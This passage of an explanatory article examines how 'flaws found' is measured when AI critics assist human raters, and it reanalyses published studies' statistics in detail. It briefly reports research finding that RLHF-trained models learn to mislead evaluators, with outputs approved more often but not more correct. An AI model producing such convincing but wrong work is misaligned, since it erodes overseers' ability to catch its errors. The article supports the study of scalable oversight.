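# Counting flaws found as an outcome measure for AI-assisted human evaluation

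## What is being counted when assisted raters are said to find more flaws?

In AI-assisted human evaluation, a person (the rater) judges a piece of work, usually text or code written by an AI model, while another AI model (the critic) points out possible flaws. A critique is a written comment that points out one possible flaw, whoever wrote it. To test whether a critic helps, researchers show its critiques to some raters (the assisted condition) and not to others (the unassisted condition), then compare the average number of flaws each group reports per item, called the flaw count. The best-known result comes from OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), in which raters with a critic found 50% more flaws in model-written summaries than raters without one. Critics have become far stronger since then, so this figure is now mainly of historical interest.

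### Why people rate AI outputs and why they miss flaws

Developers need ratings for training and for testing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters score or compare a model's outputs, and developers train the model to produce more of what the raters preferred. In testing, the ratings are the result. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for its model Claude Opus 5 lists both kinds of work, choosing preferred outputs and evaluating safety, among its crowd workers' tasks. Specialists do some of this work too. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour to attorneys.

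A rater who overlooks an error does harm in either setting, and in training the harm can compound. In 2022, OpenAI worried that models would learn to give answers that look good but contain errors people systematically fail to notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) documents a similar problem. After RLHF, human approval rose without a matching gain in correctness, and evaluators accepted more wrong outputs as right.

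*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared AI critics with paid code reviewers who had a median of five years' experience with Python. The reviewers spent a median of about fifty minutes on each example and still missed many bugs that the critics caught. McAleese and colleagues attributed this mostly to the reviewers making fewer comments, then to gaps in their knowledge (of a particular Python library, for instance), and lastly to bugs that were hard to see. Extra checking does not always help. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) found that people became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

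A critic is meant to help because checking a suggested flaw takes less effort than finding one. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's announcement, gives the example of a bug in code. According to the talk *Scalable Oversight*, the long-term aim is for human supervision to keep pace with models that may know more than their supervisors in some fields.

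Critiques are only one form of help. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested whether raters became more accurate at deciding if a sentence was factual when they could consult an assistant that supplied search results and quotations from websites. A critic's output comes in separate critiques, so researchers can also count how many end up on the rater's list.

### One summary in both conditions

The raters in the 2022 study received a passage, a question about it and a short summary that answered the question. Their job was to write as many different critiques of the summary as they could. They gave each critique a severity and a category, and rated the summary overall from 1 to 7, where 7 meant a perfect answer. For each summary, a different rater worked in each condition, and none of them had seen the passage before.

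One published sample uses a story whose narrator cannot find a co-worker named Mike. The question is what the story says about Mike's disappearance. In the summary, which a person wrote, the narrator cannot see Mike "at the court", finds him face down beside a cart, calls for an ambulance and attempts CPR, but Mike is dead.

The unassisted rater reported no flaws and gave the summary 7 out of 7.

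The assisted rater saw the same summary with a list of suggestions. The critic had generated eight critiques, and software had removed duplicates and sorted the rest by how helpful the critic estimated each one to be. One suggestion was that Mike and the narrator work at a golf course, not a court. The rater clicked a "use" button, which copied the text into the rater's own list, and added the words "Correct this." The rater then marked it as an accuracy flaw of medium severity, used none of the other suggestions and gave the summary 5 out of 7. A rater could also have rewritten the suggestion more heavily or typed in a flaw that the critic had not mentioned.

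So this summary adds 0 to the unassisted total and 1 to the assisted total. The flaw looks real, but whether it is worth two points out of seven is a matter of opinion. Two different people did the rating, so some of the gap may come from them rather than from the critic. Only an average over many summaries can separate the two effects. A second summary of the same story, written by a model, shows that the flaw count and the overall rating can be only loosely related. Each rater reported exactly one flaw in it. The unassisted rater objected, as a major flaw, that the narrator runs to the cart rather than walking, and gave the summary 4 out of 7. The assisted rater used a suggestion about irrelevant detail, called it minor, and gave the summary 6.

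The count also depends on how the form presents suggestions. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues filled in the review with the critic's comments beforehand. Reviewers often kept or deleted these comments, and less often edited or added to them. A comment therefore stays in the record unless the rater changes or deletes it, whereas under the 2022 design a suggestion enters the record only if the rater picks it. A rater in a hurry would add nothing under the 2022 design and let everything through under the 2024 design, even if they had noticed the same flaws in both.

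### Four statistics behind the same phrase

"More flaws" can refer to at least four statistics. The simplest is the flaw count, the mean number of flaws reported per item. Dividing the assisted mean by the unassisted mean gives a ratio, which is the source of phrases like "50% more". Researchers may also give the share of items in which the rater reported at least one flaw. The fourth statistic is the share of planted flaws that raters caught, which requires someone to deliberately put a known flaw into each item beforehand. Saunders and colleagues used all four, and their assisted raters scored higher than unassisted raters on each.

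The four can change by quite different amounts. Our example uses five summaries, A to E, each with one planted flaw and most with other flaws too. We invented all the figures and did the calculations ourselves. A valid flaw is a reported flaw judged real in an independent check, and no list includes the same flaw twice.

| Summary | Flaws present | Unassisted reports (of which valid) | Assisted reports (of which valid) | Who caught the planted flaw |
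|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 (2) | 3 (2) | both |
| B | 1 | 1 (0) | 2 (0) | neither |
| C | 3 | 2 (2) | 3 (2) | both |
| D | 3 | 0 | 1 (1) | assisted rater only |
| E | 2 | 0 | 1 (1) | neither |
| Total | 12 | 5 (4) | 10 (6) | 2 of 5 unassisted, 3 of 5 assisted |

From the same fifteen reports one gets:

| Statistic | Unassisted | Assisted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reports per summary | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 more |
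| Ratio of the two means | | | 100% more |
| Summaries with at least one reported flaw | 60% | 100% | 40 points, or 67% more |
| Planted flaws caught | 40% | 60% | 20 points, or 50% more |

The gain here could correctly be reported as 100%, 67% or 50%, or as 40 or 20 percentage points, so a reader who sees "50% more" in one study and "20 points more" in another cannot tell from those numbers which critic helped more. The share of summaries with at least one reported flaw also cannot rise once every summary has one, as in the assisted column here, however good any further reports are. Summary B counts as flawed in both conditions even though all the reports against it were false and nobody found the flaw it does have.

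### Precision and recall

Two standard measures of detection separate the accuracy of a rater's reports from their completeness, which a single count does not distinguish. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are valid, and recall is the share of the flaws present that the rater reported. In the example, the unassisted raters have a precision of 4 out of 5, or 80%, and a recall of 4 out of 12, or 33%. With the critic's help, recall rises to 6 out of 12, or 50%, but precision falls to 6 out of 10, or 60%.

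The flaw count is neither of these, though it depends on both. Reports multiplied by precision gives the number of valid flaws, and so does flaws present multiplied by recall. It follows that

reports per item = (flaws present per item × recall) ÷ precision.

For the assisted raters, this gives 2.4 × 0.50 ÷ 0.60 = 2.0, as in the table. Both conditions use the same summaries, so the number of flaws present cancels out of the comparison. With assistance, recall is multiplied by 1.5 and precision by 0.75, so raters report twice as many flaws (1.5 ÷ 0.75 = 2) but find only 50% more valid ones.

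The count of reported flaws can rise because recall rose or because precision fell, so the count alone does not show which happened. Suppose the assisted raters had kept all five of the unassisted reports and added five false ones. The count would have doubled, while recall stayed at 33% and precision fell to 40%. If all five additions had been valid, the count would also have doubled, but recall would have risen to 75% and precision to 90%.

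McAleese and colleagues found the same trade-off among the critics themselves. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to include a nitpick (a true but trivial flaw) or a hallucinated flaw (one that does not exist). They compared this to precision and recall, and said they did not know which balance between the two would be best for training a model.

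When researchers plant flaws, they know how many there are and can compute recall for those flaws, but not for the others. In the example, recall for planted flaws is 60% with assistance and recall for all flaws is 50%. To compute precision, the researchers also need to check everything else that the rater or the critic reported. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested AI systems without human raters by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system caught 71 of them. The study did not measure false positives, so it is unknown how many wrong objections an author would have to read along with the 71 right ones.

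### Why researchers count flaws

Saunders and colleagues gave three reasons for building their experiment around finding flaws. Finding flaws is an important part of evaluating answers in general, suggested critiques are a natural form of help for someone writing critiques, and they thought an effect of assistance would be easiest to measure on this task. They had first asked raters to compare answers, but gave that up because seeing an effect took much more effort and many more ratings.

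The last reason is sensible for a first experiment, because a measure that responds readily can show that a critic has some effect, which was still worth finding out in 2022. But the help matches the task very closely. The critic produces critiques, and the outcome is the number of critiques on the rater's list, so a rater changes the result by accepting a single suggestion. A count is also easier to obtain than a measure of accuracy because it needs no answer key. Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that, for their kind of summary, there is no robust or objective way to validate either the answers or the critiques.

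### The assumption behind the count

Developers rarely want the list of flaws for its own sake. RLHF typically uses scores and preferences, and a tester often needs a pass-or-fail verdict. A higher flaw count helps them only if finding more flaws leads raters to better overall judgments.

McAleese and colleagues say they assumed that helping raters catch more bugs would yield better training data and, eventually, a better model. Ideally, they write, they would have trained one model on ratings from assisted raters and another on ratings from unassisted raters, then compared the two models, but this was too expensive. They also note that the assumption could fail because a critic may remove some human biases but introduce new ones, which could make the training worse if they are consistent.

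Saunders and colleagues point out that occasional carelessness by raters does not hurt accuracy in the limit of unlimited training data. But when nearly everyone consistently overlooks a flaw for the same reason, more ratings only repeat the mistake. A critic that mostly catches careless slips could therefore raise the flaw count a lot and change the trained model very little. One that exposed a single common blind spot might be far more useful, even if it barely moved the count.

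Raters who notice a flaw also may not act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, human experts caught 44% of the errors researchers had planted in the system's output and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct output. Yet they revised only 21% of their own ratings where the system was wrong, against 17% where it was right. Keeping their own rating can be the correct response when the system is wrong, so these figures don't show that the experts judged badly. They do show that a study needs to record raters' decisions, as well as the flaws they notice, to measure how they respond to those flaws.

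## Where does the figure of 50% more flaws come from?

The 50% is the increase in the number of critiques that raters wrote per summary, before anyone had checked whether the critiques were right. Saunders and colleagues did check the critiques of summaries that people had written to mislead readers, and found that the number of valid critiques rose by a similar proportion. They did not check the critiques of model-written summaries, which the figure usually describes.

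### The summaries and the critic

The raters worked on topic-based summaries, which cover one aspect of a text instead of the whole. A typical question asks what an article says about a person's character or an agency's responsibilities, and the answer is at most a paragraph long. The texts were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web articles, mostly news. OpenAI's contractors wrote the questions, with instructions to choose topics for which a keyword search would not be enough.

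For the assistance experiment, the researchers picked passages of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens (very roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words) to see a larger effect. This is fair for a first demonstration, but it means the 50% applies to texts in which a reader can easily overlook something. A critic may well add less when the whole text fits on one page.

The critic was a GPT-3-style language model trained to imitate critiques written by people from the same pool of contractors as the raters in the experiment. Saunders and colleagues describe the setup as using the model to make their own raters more careful. They also thought the critic was unlikely to produce a critique that no rater would have written, and in a separate test in the paper, its critiques were less helpful than human ones. The critic therefore probably reminded raters what to check and pointed out flaws they had overlooked, while adding little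 or no knowledge that they lacked.

The critic produced its eight suggestions for each summary at different temperatures, which control how random a model's output is. The helpfulness score that decided their order was the model's estimate of the probability that a rater would call a critique valid and helpful. Raters saw the scores next to the critiques, but in the published samples they still used suggestions with scores as low as 0.04.

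Because of its training, the critic also wrote a critique even when a summary was perfect. The same model could estimate whether a summary had any flaws, and the researchers could have used that estimate to withhold suggestions, but in this experiment the assisted raters got suggestions for every summary. In another part of the paper, raters judged more than 30% of the best models' summaries to have no flaws. If the summaries in the assistance experiment were at all similar, many assisted raters were shown supposed flaws in summaries that had none.

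### Six raters for each question

Every question had three answers. The critic model wrote one of them, so in that case it was criticizing its own work. A person wrote the other two, one in good faith and one that was deliberately wrong.

Writers were told to make the misleading answers clearly wrong, but in a way that would take readers a long time to notice. The flaw was supposed to be severe, and could be a statement that contradicted a hard-to-find or implied part of the text, or the omission of an important detail that was easy to miss. Writers also recorded these planted flaws, usually one per answer, as "intended critiques".

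Each of the three answers to a question went to one rater with the critic's suggestions and another without them, making six conditions and six raters per question. None of the six had seen the passage before, so they couldn't carry over what they had learned from one version of an answer to the next.

Both groups were told to read only as much of the passage as they needed. They had no time limit and were told to work long enough to cover every possible critique at least 90% of the time, so the unassisted raters stopped when they believed they were done.

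Assisted raters took slightly longer. Each additional critique was associated with about one more minute of work, and the difference in time disappeared once the researchers controlled for the number of critiques. The assisted raters are therefore unlikely to have found more flaws only because they worked longer. This isn't a strict control, though, because the raters chose how long to spend and the assistance itself affected the number of critiques. A study would have to fix the time in both conditions to measure how much a critic adds per hour of work.

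### More critiques on every kind of answer

Assisted raters wrote more critiques than unassisted raters on all three kinds of answer. Saunders and colleagues reported an increase of "about 50%" for model-written and human-written answers combined. Most of the assisted raters' critiques came from the critic's suggestions, and they edited only 15.3% of the suggestions they used. An earlier test with four suggestions instead of eight produced a smaller gain.

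On model-written answers, unassisted raters reported at least one flaw in 54% of cases and assisted raters in 78%. This is an increase of 24 percentage points, or 44% by our own calculation. Reports rose at every level of severity, most for minor flaws, and overall ratings fell.

The increase was also uneven across types of flaw. The largest part came from coverage critiques, which are claims that the summary leaves out something relevant. Accuracy critiques, which are claims that the summary gets something wrong, rose only modestly. A one-paragraph summary of a 2,000-word text has to leave out nearly everything, so a critic can almost always name a missing detail, and whether it belonged in the summary is often a matter of taste.

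In one of the published samples, the model answers a question about what an article says the Isle of Man Treasury is responsible for. Its answer lists the annual budget, taxation, customs and excise, the census and several other responsibilities. The unassisted rater had no objections and gave it 7 out of 7. The assisted rater used a suggestion that the answer should have mentioned that the Treasury is the finance department of the island's government, and marked the omission as a flaw of medium severity. The statement is true, but the question was about responsibilities, and anyone who reads that the Treasury prepares the budget and handles taxation can guess that it is the finance department. The flaw count treats this omission the same as a wrong date or an invented fact.

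### The check with planted flaws

Saunders and colleagues saw that assisted raters might be accepting wrong suggestions, in which case part of the increase would reflect lower precision.

To find out, the researchers asked the people who had written the misleading answers to check whether the raters' critiques covered the planted flaw, and to judge whether each of the other critiques was valid. The researchers assumed that the planted flaws were valid. The results follow, with one standard error given after each ± sign.

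| Misleading answers only | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27 ± 5% | 45 ± 5% |
| Share of critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per answer | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
| Critiques per answer that were valid and novel | 0.18 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.06 |

The second row addresses the worry about false reports. Precision barely changed, so the assisted raters' lists did not contain a larger proportion of bad critiques. Both conditions used the same answers, so the rise in valid critiques from 0.62 to 0.96 means that recall rose by about 55%. This is much better evidence than the flaw count that the critic helped.

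The number of invalid critiques also rose. We calculated the total number of critiques by dividing the number of valid ones by the share judged valid. This gives about 0.85 critiques per answer without assistance and 1.35 with it, an increase of 59%. About 0.23 per answer were invalid without assistance, and about 0.39 with it. Someone who has to act on the list, for instance by correcting the summary, would therefore get about 50% more valid critiques and about 70% more invalid ones.

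An assisted rater can also report fewer flaws than an unassisted rater but be the only one to find the planted flaw. In another published sample, about the duties of Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs, the honest answer has the police service and ministry staff preventing crimes. For the misleading version, the writer deliberately replaced the police service with judges. The unassisted rater reported two flaws, both missing responsibilities, and did not notice the judges. The assisted rater reported only the error about the judges, taken from the critic's list.

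Some of the planted flaws were obvious even without a critic. In two of the ten published sets of answers, the misleading answer is just "No answer", although the text addresses the question. If there were many such cases, they would have raised the detection rate in both conditions and made the critic's contribution look smaller than it would be for well-hidden flaws.

The writer of a misleading answer knows the passage and exactly what is wrong with the answer, so the writer's verdict on whether a critique covers the planted flaw is probably reliable. For all other critiques, the verdict is just one contractor's opinion, and that contractor wrote the answer being criticized. The writers were asked only whether a critique was valid, so a true but trivial remark could pass, and the 71% doesn't measure how many of the assisted raters' critiques were nitpicks.

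More important for the headline figure, the check covered only the misleading answers, one of the three kinds. Each of these contained at least one serious flaw by design, so there was always a real flaw to point out. A model-written answer may have no flaws, but the critic will still list some. Precision could well be lower on those answers, and assistance could reduce it further, which the 71% and 73% figures do not rule out.

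### Flaws that nobody planted

A developer who uses a critic on real outputs wants it to reveal flaws that nobody planted. The study's closest measure of this is the number of valid critiques that were also novel, meaning they went beyond the planted flaw. The last row of the table shows that this number rose from 0.18 to 0.24 per answer, the smallest gain in the table.

Planted and novel flaws do not clearly account for all the valid critiques. Assisted raters found the planted flaw in 45% of cases and wrote 0.24 valid and novel critiques per answer. These add up to 0.69, but the raters wrote 0.96 valid critiques per answer in total. For unassisted raters, the same sum is 0.45 out of 0.62. The remaining 0.27 and 0.17 may be second critiques of the same planted flaw, or valid critiques too close to it to count as novel. By our own arithmetic, the gain of 0.34 valid critiques per answer consists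 of about 0.18 for planted flaws, 0.06 for novel ones and 0.10 that belongs clearly to neither. Most of the improvement that the study verified was therefore in finding planted flaws.

### How uncertain the results are

The ± figures here are one standard error, which is about half as wide as the 95% margin of error many readers expect. The 95% intervals for the planted flaws are therefore around 35% to 55% with assistance and 17% to 37% without.

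The slight overlap between those two ranges does not mean that the difference could be chance, because the uncertainty of a difference has to be calculated separately. If the two conditions are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of 5² + 5², or about 7 points. The difference of 18 points then has a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 32 points. We calculated all the intervals in this part from the published means and standard errors.

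For a ratio such as "55% more", the usual method is to work with logarithms:

ln(0.96 ÷ 0.62) ± 1.96 × √[(0.09 ÷ 0.96)² + (0.07 ÷ 0.62)²] = 0.437 ± 0.288

Converting back from logarithms gives a ratio of 1.55 with a 95% interval of about 1.16 to 2.06. In other words, the results fit anything from 16% more valid critiques to about twice as many. The same method gives these results for the three measures:

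| Misleading answers only | Difference (95% interval) | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 18 points (4 to 32) | 1.67 (1.09 to 2.54) |
| Valid critiques per answer | 0.34 (0.12 to 0.56) | 1.55 (1.16 to 2.06) |
| Valid and novel critiques per answer | 0.06 (−0.09 to 0.21) | 1.33 (0.64 to 2.77) |

The first two gains are very unlikely to be due to chance, though their size is uncertain. The third gain has a standard error of about 0.08, which is larger than the gain itself, so it cannot be distinguished from zero. Saunders and colleagues list it among their findings as "more valid and novel critiques", which correctly describes the two averages. But it is weak evidence either way on whether assistance helped raters find flaws nobody had planted, because the interval includes both no gain and a rise to more than double.

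The sample was probably not large, since about 80 to 100 independent answers would give an error of five points on percentages like 27% and 45%.

The assumption of independence is not quite right, because raters in both conditions worked on the same answers. Some answers have many obvious flaws and others have one that is easy to miss, so the two raters' results should tend to be correlated. Comparing the two raters answer by answer would remove this shared variation and usually give a narrower interval. If the correlation were 0.5, the interval for valid critiques would shrink from 1.16–2.06 to about 1.26–1.90. The difference in novel critiques would still not be statistically significant unless the correlation were above roughly 0.86, which is hard to imagine when two different people write the critiques.

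Another dependence, between ratings by the same person, could make the true uncertainty larger. The paper thanks nineteen raters by name, so each must have rated many answers. Some of the standard errors come from bootstrapping by passage, which means repeatedly resampling the passages and measuring how much the result varies. This accounts for chance in which passages were in the study but not in which raters were. A few unusually thorough raters could shift the averages if they happened to do more of the assisted work. OpenAI released the full results, including the suggestions, the raters' critiques and the planted flaws, so a paired analysis of the conditions is possible.

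### What the researchers said about their evidence

Saunders and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that some critiques found with assistance were "fairly unimportant or nit-picky", that raters may have trusted the model's summaries too much, and that raters sometimes made mistakes. When two raters judged which of the same critiques was more helpful, they agreed about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared whole answers.

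That last figure undermines part of the case for critiques, the hope that a critique would be easier to judge than the summary it criticizes. If people disagree about critiques as often as about summaries, the count of valid flaws depends a good deal on who judges their validity.

The researchers also thought the task was too easy to show the full value of a critic. Rating a summary took a person up to about ten minutes, and someone willing to read the passage could do it without help. This left little room for improvement, and a critic might be more valuable on harder work. But it would also be more difficult there to find a judge who knows which critiques are right. The researchers expected human raters to become "increasingly unreliable" as tasks get harder, and said they had not addressed how to establish the truth in such cases.

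Someone who had previously worked with the team wrote an encouraging but restrained commentary at the time. The commentator described the help as small, called the planted-flaw test the cleanest evidence in the paper, and found the control for time not entirely satisfying. The commentator thought the clearest test would be whether critiques make raters faster and more accurate, as judged by other people who have read the text carefully. The effects in that kind of comparison were small, and a clear answer would have taken a great deal of human time.

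### How the figure has been retold

The paper's own introduction is the first place where the 50% figure is used loosely. It says that raters found about 50% more critiques with assistance, and that they found the planted flaws "50% more often". But for planted flaws, the study measured a rise from 27% to 45%, which is an increase of 67%. The interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 1.09 to 2.54, so the data fit either number.

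OpenAI's June 2022 announcement correctly gives the planted-flaw result as 27% and 45%, and ties the 50% to model-written summaries. But it says raters find "50% more flaws", whereas the paper says they "find about 50% more critiques". A critique can be mistaken, and for the model-written summaries the study established only the increase in critiques.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), an overview of the company's plans, stated that critical comments increase the flaws people find in model outputs "by 50% on average", even for summaries that people wrote to be plausible but incorrect. The claim about these misleading summaries is right about the number of flaws reported, since our estimate for the misleading answers is 59%. But the overview doesn't mention the share of critiques judged valid or any uncertainty.

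The figure was later repeated in *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a collection of solutions to difficult problems with the errors marked by experts. The paper describes the 2022 study as including experiments on summaries and on artificial tasks such as arithmetic "where ground truth was clearly defined", and then reports that critiques helped people identify about 50% more flaws. The description of ground truth fits the artificial tasks, where a program could check every answer and critique, but no human raters took part in those. The 50% comes entirely from the summaries, for which Saunders and colleagues name the lack of ground truth as their first limitation.

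The later conference version, *FindTheFlaws* by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), leaves out the 50% figure and describes the tasks as relatively simple. Both versions argue for data in which experts have recorded what is wrong with each solution, so that researchers can test whether a critique identifies the actual error. In the 2022 study, only the misleading summaries had such a record, and it usually listed a single flaw.

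## How much of the gain is due to the AI?

Even if every flaw on an assisted rater's list is valid, the rater might have found some of them without a critic, by working a few minutes longer or rereading the summary. The gain is the difference between what assisted and unassisted raters find, so it depends on how hard the unassisted raters tried as well as on how good the critic is.

### The unassisted count depends on when raters stop

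Raters rarely know whether they have found every flaw. They stop when they think they have done enough, and pay and instructions influence that judgment. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, measured this with a proofreading task. They put 20 spelling errors into articles of 500 to 700 words and offered online workers 50 cents to find them. Some workers learned after accepting the job that they would get an extra dollar whatever they did, and they found 1.3 more errors on average than workers without a bonus. Among workers without a bonus, a promise to pay anyone who found at least one error reduced the average by 1.5 errors. The offers were assigned at random, so they caused these differences.

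The wording of the bonus also affected how many errors workers found. Those who could earn it by finding 25% of the errors that others had found caught 1.9 more errors than those who had to find five, although 25% of 20 errors is also five.

In the 2022 summary experiment, Saunders and colleagues paid raters by the hour and asked for near-complete coverage, which should have kept the unassisted count fairly high. If they had paid a fixed amount per summary, raters would have had a reason to hurry. Because accepting a suggestion takes little work, the unassisted count would probably have fallen more than the assisted one, and the same critic would have appeared more helpful.

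More effort doesn't help with every task. Ho and colleagues found little or no improvement from bonuses when workers transcribed handwriting or heavily accented speech. A rater who doesn't know a Python library won't spot its misuse by reading the code for longer. Better pay and clearer instructions are therefore alternatives to a critic that makes up for missing effort, but not to one that supplies missing knowledge. If McAleese and colleagues were right that short reviews were the main reason their reviewers missed bugs, much of their critics' advantage was the kind that more effort from reviewers could reduce.

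Finding one flaw can also lead people to stop looking for others. In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to find faint faces hidden in photographs of forests. Participants found 58% of the hard-to-see faces when the photograph contained only one face, but 48% when it also contained an easy one. Those who had found the easy face and missed the hard one gave up after 12.8 seconds, compared with 16.5 seconds when they had missed the only face. Earlier studies of radiologists gave mixed evidence on whether early stopping causes such misses.

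Raters in the summary experiments reported only about one flaw per summary, so it matters a lot whether they keep looking after the first. A list of suggestions could encourage them to continue or make them feel that they are done once they have accepted a good one, and we don't know which effect is stronger.

### No suggestions, four or eight

Early in their project, Saunders and colleagues tested whether the number of suggestions affects the result. The ± figures are again one standard error.

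| Critiques shown | Critiques found | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 ± 0.05 | 6.27 ± 0.31 |
| Four | 1.06 ± 0.07 | 5.82 ± 0.27 |
| Eight | 1.31 ± 0.08 | 6.26 ± 0.27 |

Raters took about the same time with eight suggestions as with none, so the gain probably did not come from working longer. We calculate a 95% interval for the difference in time of about 0.8 minutes in either direction. Raters with four suggestions were about half a minute faster than those with none, but that could be chance.

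The count rose by 43% with four suggestions and by 77% with eight (our calculation). In the later main experiment, also with eight, it rose by the well-known 50%. The size of the gain from AI assistance therefore varies, even within one project. The first four suggestions added 0.32 critiques and the second four added nearly as many, 0.25, so the count might have kept rising with a longer list. However, our 95% interval for the second increase is wide (0.04 to 0.46).

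The gain may have risen because a longer list covers more of the real flaws, or because it gives raters more chances to accept something. With eight suggestions, the gain was one extra critique for every fourteen suggestions shown, so raters who occasionally accepted a suggestion regardless of its merit would have produced similar figures. The main experiment gives some evidence against this second explanation, because the share of valid critiques on misleading answers hardly changed with assistance. But nobody checked whether the critiques were valid in the test with four and eight suggestions.

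Researchers also choose how long the list is. McAleese and colleagues had their critic generate many candidate reviews for each program and picked the one with the highest sum of a quality score and a bonus for each comment. By changing the bonus, they could vary the average number of comments per review from two to five. Raters who start from such a review will tend to report more flaws when the bonus is larger.

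Suggestions can also replace flaws that raters would have found themselves. In the main 2022 experiment, assisted raters used about as many suggestions as the total number of flaws that unassisted raters found. Since the assisted total was about 50% higher, assisted raters must have written only around half as many critiques of their own as unassisted raters did. We roughly estimate that the critic supplied two thirds of the assisted list, but that only one third of the list was a gain over working alone.

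### What another minute of work is worth

An unassisted rater probably could not have found another flaw by working for one more minute, even though each additional critique in the main experiment went with about one more minute of work. In the earlier test, unassisted raters took 6.27 minutes to find 0.74 flaws, or about eight and a half minutes per flaw. Most of that time presumably went into reading. The extra minute in the main experiment is more likely the time it takes to write down a flaw after noticing it and to choose a severity and category.

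Other things could produce the same pattern. A bad summary gives raters more to write about, and careful raters both take longer and find more. Ho and colleagues saw a similar correlation in proofreading, where each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more errors found, but that correlation could also have other explanations.

### Revising one's own marks, another person's or a machine's

*MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), a Google study of translation errors, measured how much a second look adds without any AI. It used a standard method called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which professional translators mark each stretch of text that is wrong (an error span) and give it a category and a severity. A formula then turns the marks into a score.

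Three raters marked flaws in each news text, translated either from Chinese into English or from English into German. In a second round, one of the three revised their own marks and the other two revised each other's. Two of the three also revised marks from automatic systems, one based on GPT-4 and the other on Gemini 1.0 Pro, both now old models. Raters saw the earlier marks on the screen and could delete them, change them or add new ones. Riley and colleagues did not tell the raters where the marks came from.

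The results below are percentages of the number of earlier marks. The first figure in each cell is for Chinese–English and the second for English–German.

| Who made the earlier marks | Deleted | Changed | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same rater | 10.9 / 10.2 | 7.8 / 6.4 | 81.3 / 83.4 | 30.1 / 41.0 |
| Another rater | 25.3 / 20.9 | 12.8 / 11.7 | 61.9 / 67.3 | 59.2 / 54.6 |
| An automatic system | 28.7 / 24.9 | 23.3 / 27.6 | 48.0 / 47.5 | 173.8 / 202.1 |

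The first row matters most for studies of AI critics. Professional translators who do this work regularly added 30% and 41% more marks just by going over their own work again. After subtracting the marks they deleted, their lists were 19% and 31% longer (our calculation). A study that compares one unassisted pass with an assisted condition that includes a second look could find a gain of this size even if the critic contributed nothing.

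The very large additions in the last row mostly reflect how short the automatic lists were, rather than a big effect of AI assistance. In the first round, the human raters marked 2.7 times as many errors as the automatic systems. We estimate from this that raters who started with a machine's marks ended up with about 0.9 times as many errors as in an ordinary first pass for Chinese–English, and about 1.0 times as many for English–German. The estimate is rough because the percentages are averages over raters. Still, starting with a machine's marks seems to have increased the flaw count little or not at all, while starting with another person's marks led to lists about a third longer than that person's original.

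### Would raters notice false marks?

Riley and colleagues tested whether raters simply leave existing marks in place, using one document for each language pair. They marked random stretches of one or two tokens (words or parts of words) as major errors, avoiding text that any of the three original raters had marked. To make the false marks less conspicuous, they mixed in the real marks of whichever rater had marked the most errors.

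Raters deleted most of the false marks, but kept 12.8% unchanged in Chinese–English and 24.8% in English–German. Riley and colleagues had expected them to keep almost none. Raters differed widely. The median rater kept 8.8% in Chinese–English and 13.5% in English–German, but one English–German rater kept 78.8%. In a small study, one such rater could noticeably raise the assisted flaw count.

A few of the "false" marks may have landed on real errors, since the raters' second look shows that they miss some. But a random word marked as a major error should be among the easiest false flaws to reject. A critic's false suggestions come with a plausible explanation, so I expect raters to accept more of them.

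### Did the revised marks get better?

Since there is no answer key for translation errors, Riley and colleagues used agreement between raters as evidence of quality, and measured it in two ways. Span agreement compares which characters two raters marked as wrong, with half credit if they chose different severities. Ranking agreement is the share of translation pairs for which both raters scored the same translation higher or both scored the two equally. Both measures run from 0 to 1.

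Agreement increased when people revised the lists without AI. Ranking agreement between two first-pass lists was 0.526 for Chinese–English and 0.572 for English–German. It rose to 0.566 and 0.659 when one rater had revised their own list and the other had revised a third person's. Riley and colleagues used the revised human lists as a stand-in for the truth. The next table compares three kinds of list with a reference that a different rater produced by revising another person's marks.

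| List compared with the reference | Span agreement | Ranking agreement |
|---|---|---|
| First pass | 0.332 / 0.368 | 0.530 / 0.579 |
| Own marks, revised | 0.348 / 0.412 | 0.553 / 0.641 |
| Machine's marks, revised | 0.375 / 0.428 | 0.552 / 0.630 |

Starting from a machine's marks gave better agreement on both spans and rankings than a first pass did. Compared with a second look at one's own marks, it gave better agreement on spans but slightly worse agreement on rankings. A comparison with the first pass alone would have made the AI seem responsible for an improvement that a second look could largely have produced too.

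Starting from the AI's marks did save raters time. Revising them took 12% less time than a first pass for Chinese–English and 2% less for English–German, whereas a rater who revises their own marks must also do the first pass.

Raters who agree more aren't necessarily more accurate. They can agree on the same mistake, and longer lists can overlap more by chance. List length probably doesn't explain the gain from the machine's marks, because those lists were about as long as first-pass lists. However, Riley and colleagues report no margins of error, and some of the differences are tiny.

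### Controls that isolate the AI's part

A study needs several comparison conditions to find out what the critic itself contributed. We invented the figures in this example. The example counts only valid flaws, so adding bad suggestions to a list doesn't raise the score.

| Condition | Valid flaws per item | What the comparison with the assisted condition rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted, raters stop when they like | 1.00 | |
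| Unassisted, with as much time as assisted raters | 1.10 | The gain comes only from longer work |
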